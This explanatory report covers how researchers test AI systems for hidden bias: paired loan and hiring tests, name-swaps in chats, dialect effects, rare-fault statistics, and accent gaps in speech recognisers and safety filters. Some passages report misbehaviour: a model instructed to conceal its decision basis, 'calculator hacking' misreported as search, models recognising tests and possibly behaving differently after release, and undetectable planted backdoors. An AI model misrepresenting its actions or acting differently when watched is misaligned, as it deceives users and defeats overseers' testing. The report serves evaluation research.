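Every gender bias on the list favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group, the reverse of what the 2004 experiment found among employers. The researchers suggest that developers may have overcorrected when training the models to avoid discrimination, but they did not test this by comparing base models with the assistants built from them. Their hiring test used only one job description, for a software engineer, so the preference for women might not hold for other jobs, such as nursing.

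The preference for Spanish speakers was new. To see whether the models simply valued language skills, the researchers repeated the hiring test on four other models with French, German and Mandarin. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. Mandarin had a large effect in one model. This suggests the models were responding partly to ethnicity, although each comparison used only 200 pairs.

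Whether a bias counts as hidden depends on the model and the task. One racial detail appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers to the original university applications but in only 6% of GPT-4.1's, so the bias counted as hidden only in GPT-4.1. Excluding biases that a model often mentions can also remove the largest effects. Flawless English raised acceptance in the hiring task by 21.5 points, but the tested model's reasoning mentioned it 79% of the time, so it didn't count as hidden. Anyone who reads the reasoning can spot that preference, but rejected applicants usually see only the decision.

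Although all 52 biases passed a strict test, only 35 have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. This is probably because the formula for the intervals treats the two versions as independent samples, which loses the precision gained by pairing them. For the religion result, the published interval is 0.4 to 7.0 points, while analysing the illustrative counts as pairs gives 2.2 to 5.2.

The effect sizes deserve more caution because strict thresholds tend to inflate the effects that pass them. At typical sample sizes, the procedure could reliably detect only gaps of about 4 to 5 points, so a true gap of 2 points mostly passes when chance exaggerates it. Arcuschin and colleagues call the effect sizes lower bounds because strict thresholds suppress borderline findings, but losing those findings makes the list of biases too short without making the listed effects underestimates.

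A robustness check supports this. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B judge three new sets of rewrites for nine hiring details, four of which they had reported as biases. The gaps averaged 1.6 points for those four and 2.0 for the other five, which included willingness to relocate. A detail's absence from the list of reported biases is therefore weak evidence that it has no effect. Five searches of the loan task for the same model also gave somewhat different lists. Gender appeared in all five lists, but minority ethnicity appeared in only two.

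To measure how often the procedure misses a bias, the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to decide loan applications based on a particular detail and to conceal this in its reasoning. The procedure detected 34 of 40 such instructions. However, the instructions told the model to approve or reject every time the detail appeared, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the procedure would detect a bias that changes three decisions in a hundred.

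### Swapping the user's name in real chats

A loan decision is easy to score because the answer is yes or no. Most people use chatbots for other tasks, such as drafting a letter or a story, where no single word shows which user received the better answer. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the paired test to these tasks.

ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time of the study it had access to a name in about 15% of chats. The researchers collected 1.1 million distinct opening messages from real conversations in late 2023 and early January 2024, and many of these messages were sorted into 66 common tasks. Models then answered each message twice, once as though the user had a typically female name and once as though the name were typically male. To protect privacy, GPT-4o rather than human raters compared the answers.

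When the researchers told GPT-4o which answer had gone to which group, it classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again after they swapped the labels. They therefore hid the labels and asked GPT-4o whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would go to whom.

The score also corrects for coincidence. Suppose users ask for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the model picks a meaning at random. In a quarter of the pairs, the woman will receive education projects and the man engineering ones, and in another quarter the reverse will happen. Subtracting one rate from the other gives a score of zero.

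Across random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest in story writing, where the old GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task. If chats with a stored name resemble the rest, a rate of 0.1% would affect about 150 in every million ChatGPT conversations. No individual user could notice such a pattern. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how accurate or clear the answers were.

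The gender result is the most trustworthy part of the study. On 50 pairs of answers from public chats, GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings. The correlation was about 0.75 for comparisons of Black or Asian names with white ones, but only 0.34 for Hispanic names. GPT-4o also judged that answers to users with female names used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs. People might not notice this difference, since human ratings of simplicity agreed only loosely with GPT-4o's.

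The study also shows how a developer could use paired tests during training. The researchers examined four models before reinforcement learning and found gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times as common as in the finished models. For the prompt "What is 44:4", the early version of GPT-4o mini gave a user named Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants and a user named Anthony an answer about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished version gave both users the answer that 44 divided by 4 equals 11.

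Small choices by the tester had large effects, though. Names saved in ChatGPT's memory led to stereotypes about twice as often as names in the user's written profile. In the ECE request, changing "5" to "some" removed the difference between the two names. A developer who tests only one wording and one way of storing names could easily miss a bias.

### Dialect instead of a stated identity

People from different groups also write differently, which swapping names doesn't capture. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested models' reactions to African American English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), they found that models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named the group, but judged people negatively when only their dialect implied their race. The gap was especially large in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4.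 Training had apparently suppressed open prejudice but not covert prejudice. Reward models may add to the problem, since they often give texts in the dialect lower scores.

Haq and Saldías compared the effects of stated identity and dialect in two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked each model to complete about 2,200 sentence openings on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others, the user wrote the request in African American English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. A control version used standard English and stated no identity.

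Stating that the user was Black instead of white raised Gemma's estimated chance of refusing by 7.5 percentage points. Qwen never refused. Haq and Saldías also concluded that dialect works as a "jailbreak", meaning that it gets a request past the model's safeguards. Their counts of evasive answers from Gemma give only partial support to this:

| Version of the request | Evasive answers | Approximate share |
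|---|---:|---:|
| Stated identity: Black | 630 | 29% |
| African American English | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish | 16 | Under 1% |

African American English drew slightly more evasions than standard English did. The big drop came from removing the statement of identity, which also removed the user's gender and job. Singlish may have had an effect of its own. Calling these answers refusals is also debatable, because only 38 of the 1,743 failures to complete a sentence were outright refusals on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is a fairly natural response to half a sentence.

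Answers to requests in dialect were also a little more negative in tone, relative to Wikipedia's wording. On a scale where a wholly negative text scores 1, the difference from the white profile was 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singlish. Some of the extra negativity came from more direct answers. When asked about the politician Jesse Jackson Jr., the models told users writing in dialect that he had gone to prison, but gave vague answers about legal trouble to users who stated a minority identity.

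A more basic weakness is that the researchers wrote only one sentence of instructions in each dialect, with help from a language model, and reused it for every topic. Thousands of answers can show precisely how a model reacts to that sentence, but not how it reacts to the many ways people actually speak the dialect.

### Whether reasoning reduces the bias

Reasoning before answering could let a model correct an initial bias. Several researchers have examined this with word association tests, which are adapted from a psychological test of implicit bias in people. The tester gives a model a list of words, say five about careers and five about the home, and asks it to assign each to "Ben" or "Julia". The score is the share of career words given to Ben plus the share of home words given to Julia, minus 1. A model that assigns words at random scores about 0, and one that always follows the stereotype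 scores 1. A model that follows the stereotype for four of the five words in each group scores 0.6.

Two 2026 studies reached different results on whether reasoning reduces implicit bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* compared models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning lowered bias scores for some models and topics. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues found bias in all ten models they tested, most strongly for race and socioeconomic status, and step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce it. The two findings may be compatible, because an average over ten models could hide a large improvement in a few of them.

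Messi Lee and Calvin Lai measured the length of models' reasoning in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025). People sort words more slowly when the required pairing goes against a stereotype. Similarly, most of the reasoning models they tested wrote more reasoning tokens for such pairings. Longer reasoning does no harm by itself, but it can reveal an association that doesn't show in the final answer.

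Jia and colleagues found that these associations affect decisions, since stronger ones predicted discriminatory choices in medical tasks. Arcuschin and colleagues compared loan decisions by two models built from the same base: QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was not. Each had three unverbalised biases. Both favoured minority applicants, but only QwQ-32B favoured women, and only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct favoured a formal tone. Reasoning may still shrink biases without removing them. Karvonen and Marks, who used the same résumés as Arcuschin and colleagues, found gaps of 6 to 12% that became smaller when the models reasoned first.

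### Where paired tests fall short

These experiments suggest that a hidden bias can sometimes be found without looking inside the model. Arcuschin and colleagues used only the models' decisions and written reasoning to discover a preference for Spanish speakers that nobody had asked them to look for. Some of the models had been public for months when they published the finding, including Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025. But the method doesn't require a released model, so each model's developer could have run the same search before release.

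The main difficulty is changing only one detail. When GPT-4.1-mini lengthened or shortened résumés, it also added or removed accomplishments, so a preference for the longer version might have been reasonable. To make candidates look younger, it deleted years of experience. GPT-5.2 detected both problems, and its check eliminated 235 of the 556 proposed details overall, including 65% of those in the hiring task. The researchers never tested the eliminated details on any model, so an employer could not conclude from the absence of age in the results that a model doesn't discriminate by age.

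Some flawed pairs pass the check. In one published example, Gemma 3 27B rejected a request for a $73,937 vacation loan when it was written in casual language and approved it when it was written in formal language. But the casual applicant wanted to relax and have some great times, while the formal one wanted a holiday for "my family and me". The number of people going on holiday changed along with the tone, and a loan officer might care about that. Names have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a first name can suggest age and religion as well as gender and race.

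A paired test also depends on somebody thinking of the right detail to change. Using o3 to suggest details widened the search, but o3 was given only 30 inputs for each task, and its instructions steered it towards factors that should not influence the decision. The results can also depend on the language of the test. When Arcuschin and colleagues adapted an earlier study of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found six significant biases in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. If a bias depends on a rare phrase, testing even the right hypothesis may require a far larger sample than these studies used.

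The tester also has to choose what to measure in the answers. A yes-or-no decision leaves little to choose from, but an open conversation has thousands of features she could measure. In the case of OpenAI's goblins, a tester who sent the same questions under the Nerdy personality and the default one would have had an ideal pair, but she would have missed the goblins if she had compared only the accuracy of the answers. A habit that appears equally under every setting is even harder to detect, because comparing the model with itself cancels it out. To find it, she would need to compare the model with an earlier version, another company's model or human writing.

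## Calculations of how much testing a rare bias demands

After deciding what to vary and what to measure, a tester must decide how many conversations to run. Basic probability gives the number, which is large for rare or slight biases. These calculations are the main theoretical support for the claim that testing only a system's answers is slow.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction $p$ of conversations, and a tester runs $n$ randomly chosen conversations without finding it. Each conversation avoids the fault with probability $1-p$, so all of them avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$. If that probability is below 5%, the clean result would be surprising, and she can reject that value of $p$. The largest value she cannot reject satisfies

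$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean conversations, the fault could still occur as often as once in 1,000. If a very large product holds an assumed 100 million conversations a day, up to 100,000 of them could be faulty. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot show that. Lowering the limit to 100 a day would take 3 million clean conversations. The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every fault. If her grading software misses half of them, the limit doubles.

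OpenAI now tests on roughly this scale. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having an unreleased model write a new one. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, but it still does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million. If users had 100 million conversations a day, they would meet that fault about ten times a day.

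Some faults appear rarely even when the tester asks the right question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A test that asks each question once would miss nearly all of these harmful answers.

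### Why slight biases need many pairs

To detect a bias like Claude Sonnet 4's preference for loan applicants from minority religions, a tester needs matched pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. She can't just count faults, because no single decision is clearly a fault. The number of pairs she needs depends on how strong the preference is.

In the illustrative counts for the 3.7-point gap, McNemar's statistic was 24.4 over 2,500 pairs. With the same proportions in 200 pairs, there would be about 18 flips one way and 10 or 11 the other. The statistic would fall to about 1.95, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 16% of the time. A tester with 200 pairs has only about a 29% chance of getting a significant result, even though the bias is just as strong.

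If $d$ is the share of pairs with different decisions and $\Delta$ is the gap in approval rates, the number of pairs required is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\, d}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is the score that counts as significant, 1.96 at the usual 5% threshold, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 if the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Because the gap is squared, halving it quadruples the number of pairs needed. The table keeps $d$ at 14.2%, as in the loan example. Its last column applies the stricter threshold that a tester needs to check 84 details at once.

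| Gap in approval rates | Pairs needed for one planned test | Pairs needed for each of 84 tests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 points | 110 | 260 |
| 3.7 points | 800 | 1,900 |
| 1 point | 11,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.5 points | 45,000 | 104,000 |

Arcuschin and colleagues made a similar calculation for their search, assuming that 20% of pairs would get different decisions. With 200 pairs, they could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 8.9 points, or 13.1 points at a significance threshold of 0.1%. None of the 52 biases they reported exceeded 6 points.

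### Many suspicions and many combinations

The stricter threshold again comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by 84. Without it, independent tests of 84 harmless details would have a $1 - 0.95^{84}$, or about 99%, chance of producing at least one false alarm. The correction works even if the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. But it also makes the tests less sensitive. With only 200 pairs, the chance of detecting the 3.7-point gap falls from 29% to about 2%.

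Testing more suspicions requires more pairs mainly because each suspicion needs its own rewritten pairs. The stricter threshold has a smaller effect. To detect that gap, a tester would need about 1,900 pairs for each of 84 suspicions, or about 160,000 in total. With a million suspicions, the tester would need about 4,100 pairs for each, or about 4.1 billion in total.

The number of cases to test grows quickly when a bias depends on several conditions together. Ten groups of users, 20 topics and ten languages make 2,000 combinations. Running 3,000 clean conversations for each combination would take 6 million in total. If the tester wants 95% confidence that all 2,000 limits hold at once, she needs about 10,600 for each, or 21 million in total.

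She can avoid much of this testing if the bias is broad. A preference for one gender that extends across topics and languages will show up when she pools the results. A bias confined to one combination of group, topic and language takes much more testing to find. Suppose an assistant gives bad advice in 10% of conversations with one group, on one topic, in one language. If all the combinations are equally common, that is one conversation in 20,000, and a random sample of 3,000 has an 86% chance of missing it. But 30 conversations in the right combination would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one case. Knowing where to look therefore helps far more than running more conversations, and much of the argument about access concerns how a tester could learn this.

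### When tests differ from use

All these calculations assume that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the system behaves the same way in both. If nobody in the test writes in a certain dialect, a million conversations with no sign of bias set no upper limit on how often the bias appears for people who do. Small differences in wording can also matter. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

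OpenAI can check the assumption by comparing its forecasts with what happens after release. Its typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst one for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and much less to changes in what users asked. Running more conversations in the same simulation would have reduced random error but not the errors caused by those differences.

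The system may also respond to the test itself. OpenAI and other researchers have found that models often recognise when they are being tested. Testers look for signs of this partly in a model's written reasoning. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports that pre-release testing indicates a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and behave differently after release. A hidden bias could also escape detection without any deception, because a model might take more care to be fair when a prompt looks like a fairness test. A long series of résumés that differ only in the name may well look like one.

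Realistic prompts seem to help. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from a test, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests, most of which were synthetic. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

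### The argument for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. The rule of three is consistent with this, because its limit holds only if the test queries are sampled randomly from real use. Even then, it limits how often a fault occurs and doesn't rule out that some input can trigger it. Casper and colleagues add that there are so many possible inputs that testers must guess which ones are relevant. Testers therefore tend to miss failures outside the usual test sets.

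Their other arguments would hold even if testers could make unlimited queries. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. And developers can learn little about the cause of a problem from answers alone, so they may have no better remedy than training on the bad examples, which may not fix it.

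They illustrate the advantage of inspection with flattery. Suppose an auditor worries that a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Testing the answers can only produce examples. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers. The logic is sound, but that result is unlikely for a capable model. If a user has mentioned her politics, the model must retain that information to answer questions about it later. A classifier would then find it, but the auditor would still have to test separately whether it affects the model's other answers.

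### Searching instead of sampling

The large numbers above apply to random sampling, which testers don't have to use. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search in stages using only a model's answers. They generate prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, create variations on them and repeat. If they keep the most extreme tenth at each stage, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and they track that probability as they go.

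The method estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. Length suits this kind of search because a slightly longer answer shows that the search is getting closer. A bias that appears only when an exact phrase is present gives no such sign of progress. The researchers did not test for bias. They also drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, so they do not present the probabilities as estimates of how often users would encounter the behaviour.

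Another approach extracts more information from each question. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that each question would produce a bad answer, even if it had not yet done so. The highest probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of questions grew. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. If each tenfold increase in questions halves the exponent, the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 questions and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. The method is useful for planning, but it assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same distribution. Most of the experiments also used the model's probabilities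 for particular words, which a public chat window does not show.

Access to activations makes the search even more efficient. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then give each harmful answer less weight to correct for the change. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the altered one. In 500 samples, the altered model gives about 50 harmful answers. Each counts as one thousandth of an answer, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.001/500$, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably have produced none in 500 attempts. In their experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach matching results. Directed search therefore weakens the claim that outside testing must be impractically slow, but it also supports Casper and colleagues' argument that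 testers can search better with inside access.

Testing a model's answers can also reveal problems that nobody specified in advance. After releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI established that its automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. The audit had advantages that outside testers usually lack, including access to private conversations and, for some behaviours, the model's written reasoning.

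Inspecting the weights does not guarantee that a bias will be found either. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting models are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberately planted flaws are practically impossible to detect even with access to the weights. An accidental bias may be much easier to find because nobody is trying to hide it, but the proof rules out any guarantee that inspection will reveal every flaw.

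## Separate measurements of speech recognisers and safety filters

Components with narrower tasks are easier to test. A speech recogniser should write down what a speaker said, and a safety filter should flag harmful text and let everything else through. A tester can automatically score the recogniser on recordings with correct transcripts, and the filter on texts that people have already labelled. She needs a way to send inputs directly to each component, but she doesn't need access to its weights.

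### Word error rate and what an average hides

The standard score for a recogniser is its word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's transcript with a correct one made by a person. It counts the substituted words ($S$), deleted words ($D$) and inserted words ($I$), and divides the total by the number of words spoken ($N$):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speaker whose first language is Nkore, a Ugandan language, reading out "draw me a sheep". A speech recogniser from NVIDIA transcribed this as "turn me a say". Two of the four words are wrong, so the word error rate is 50%.

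The formula gives every word the same weight. If a tenant asks "can my landlord not return the deposit" and the recogniser drops "not", the error rate is one in seven, or 14%, the same as if it had dropped "the".

Averaging over speakers can also hide a recogniser's worsening performance for a smaller group. Suppose 95% of the words in a test come from speakers of mainstream American English, with an error rate of 5%, and the other 5% come from speakers of another variety, with an error rate of 30%. The average error rate is 6.25%. If the next version lowers the first rate to 4% but raises the second to 45%, the average falls to 6.05%, and a developer who looks only at the average will release the new version as an improvement.

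Real test collections can be even more lopsided. In VoxPopuli, a collection of European speech that several developers use, accented English makes up 29 of 1,800 transcribed hours. An extra 30 errors per 100 words in those 29 hours would raise the overall error rate by only about 0.5 errors per 100 words.

### Five commercial recognisers in 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 short recordings from each group by length and by the speaker's age and gender, which gave them about 20 hours of speech. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser, the most accurate of the five, had rates of 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's, the least accurate,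 had 0.45 and 0.23. The error rate was above 0.5, which arguably makes a transcript useless, for 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Recognisers of that period generally combined an acoustic model, which matches sounds to possible words, with a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is. The companies kept both private, so Koenecke and colleagues had to narrow down the cause without access to either. Unfamiliar vocabulary couldn't explain the gap, because 98 to 99% of the words each group spoke appeared somewhere in the recognisers' transcripts. The researchers then tested public language models on the correct transcripts, as stand-ins for the private ones. The Black speakers' sentences were slightly easier for these models to predict on average, partly because those speakers used fewer different words.

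Finally, they compared 206 matched utterances in which Black and white speakers had said the same words, such as "and my mother was a". Most of the recognisers still made about twice as many errors for the Black speakers. Since the words were identical, the researchers concluded that the errors came mainly from the acoustic models, which had probably learned from too few recordings of Black speakers. They did this without seeing any weights or training data, although their evidence about the language models is indirect. The public stand-ins did show a bias, rating "he a pastor", a normal construction in African American English, as much less predictable than "he's a pastor".

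One weakness of the study is that the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025), Scott, Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest. Four automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, tested in 2022, had average error rates of 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican American speakers. The recordings were word lists, which are easier to control than conversation but less like ordinary use. Each group had only four speakers.

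Scott and colleagues attribute much of the gap to vowels. For example, some speakers pronounce "caught" and "cot" differently, but the recognisers sometimes wrote "cot" for both. But of the 2,075 errors Google's recogniser made on the African American speakers' recordings, only 11 coincided with the three pronunciation features for which the researchers published counts. The gap itself is better established than this explanation. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of the field, found higher error rates for speakers of African American English across studies.

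### Whether newer recognisers have closed the gap

Metzger and colleagues tested whether larger models trained on more speech solve this problem without special effort. They evaluated 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of recordings that none of the recognisers' developers had used for their own evaluations. In each set they compared a standard accent, usually mainstream American English, with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

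Averaged over the 16 recognisers, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish compared with southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented compared with mainstream American English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one, the recogniser that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the British and Irish set, the gap widened again with each of the latest releases, back to about its historical average.

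The researchers also looked at setbacks, where a later recogniser did worse than an earlier one. The table gives the average setback in percentage points of word error rate.

| Recordings | Accent with the most errors | Average setback for that accent | Average setback for the standard accent |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| L2-Arctic, read aloud | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, spontaneous | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
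| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR-83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSTAR, human rights declaration | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ALLSTAR, first hearing-test list | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSTAR, second hearing-test list | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The difference was statistically significant in six of the eight sets, all but the Speech Accent Archive and OpenSLR-83. The largest drop was 65 points, for Nkore-accented English, between a December 2022 version of OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS from May 2023. Meta had built MMS to recognise more than 1,000 languages, but covering more languages did not prevent the drop for people who speak English with an uncommon accent. Whisper users would not have received MMS as an automatic update, but a firm that switched to it because it was newer would have seen this drop.

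These results probably overstate the typical gap, because picking the accent with the most errors in each set favours extreme results, especially when an accent has few speakers. ALLSTAR has 102 non-native speakers from 21 language backgrounds, or about five for each. In the spontaneous L2-Arctic set, the standard-accent comparison is a single recording of one of the researchers. The evidence that gaps are not shrinking is also weaker than it looks. With only 16 recognisers, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to count as significant, so a slow improvement could easily go undetected.

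The finding about developers' own tests doesn't have these problems. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English speech in the developers' technical reports, and only 12 of them used recordings chosen with accents in mind. Mainstream American English was always included, so a developer would notice if a change made recognition worse for that variety, but nobody was checking for this in most other accents.

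Many recent recognisers use a full language model to produce the transcript, which raises the worry that a model trained mostly on standard written English will "correct" speech that differs from it. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open recognisers, five of which use a language model in this way. Everyone in one of the speech collections read from the same set of prompts, so differences in wording couldn't explain the results. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine recognisers, but the gap was not consistently worse in those that used a language model.

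Whether the gap between Black and white speakers has narrowed depends on how it is measured. The most accurate recogniser in this test, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had error rates of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. The difference is about 6 percentage points, compared with 16 in the 2020 study, but the ratio is 3 to 1, compared with about 1.8 to 1. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because this test used prompted sentences, which are easier to recognise than the interviews used in 2020. Still, a company could truthfully report a smaller difference while an outside group truthfully reported a larger ratio. Ginjala and colleagues recommend publishing both the difference and the ratio.

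They also found that tests on clean recordings can miss a bias that appears in ordinary ones. When they inserted silence equal to a quarter of a recording's length, the error rate of the smallest Whisper model rose about fourfold for speakers with African accents but barely changed for Canadians.

### What users do when recognition fails

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. One participant's phone called the wrong person, and another's dictated message came out with the opposite meaning. Twenty-eight had changed how they spoke in order to be understood. That share is not representative, because the researchers had recruited people who already believed that their way of speaking caused errors. Even so, when asked what was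 to blame, most participants named the technology, and only five named their own speech.

Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of less common varieties of American English in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. When recognition failed, 82.8% repeated themselves and 49.8% stopped using the technology. All participants reported regularly using voice technology, so "stopped" must often mean giving up on a task or product rather than on speech recognition altogether. About half (51.2%) said that assistants had taken their words out of context or done something they hadn't asked for. The survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also sometimes have to repeat themselves.

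Some of these users understood that the developers hadn't designed the technology with them in mind but still blamed themselves. One participant in Tucson described always wondering "what am I doing wrong". Another, on the Gulf Coast, used a "white voice" with Siri when they wanted a quick result.

This behaviour makes the bias harder for a company to find in its usage data. Users who switch to a more standard accent supply recordings that the recogniser handles well, and users who give up supply none, so the error rate on real traffic could fall even if the recogniser had not improved. Testing on a fixed set of recordings avoids this problem.

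### How safety filters learn to flag harmless text

Filters have shown similar bias. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two large collections of tweets that paid workers had labelled for offensive or abusive content. Software estimated the dialect of each tweet from its words. One classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%.

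A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the workers labelled 900 of 1,000 tweets in the dialect as offensive and the other 100 as harmless. A classifier that flags 891 of the first group and 46 of the second is right 945 times, so it is 94.5% accurate, but it also flags nearly half of the harmless tweets. Anyone who checked only accuracy would conclude that the classifier worked especially well for this dialect.

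The labels were part of the problem. Sap and colleagues had new workers rate, from 0 to 1, whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Tweets in African American English got an average rating of 0.55 when workers saw only the text and 0.44 when the instructions mentioned the dialect. A filter trained on the first set of ratings will repeat the workers' misreadings. A developer who also tests the filter with labels from the same workers will count many of its false flags as correct, so even the 46.3% false-flag rate may be too low.

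False flags can also come from words that name a group of people. In an invented training set, 10% of texts are abusive, but 160 of the 200 texts containing the word "gay" are insults. A filter that relies on the word alone will estimate an 80% chance of abuse for "my gay son graduated today". This can happen even if every text is labelled correctly, because the developer has collected too few harmless texts that contain the word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2021 test in which four classifiers, two of them commercial, correctly passed only about 18 to 40% of harmless sentences in which people used a slur for their own group. The same classifiers handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because their training data contained plenty of it.

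Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open systems in eleven languages, from a simple keyword list to two current filters built on language models. The test texts included harmful messages and harmless ones that looked similar. They measured how often each system gave the harmful text the higher score and compared the results with the accuracy of individual native speakers. Guessing would be right half the time. The systems were less accurate than the native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guesswork in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so they had a wider gap between the best-served and worst-served languages.

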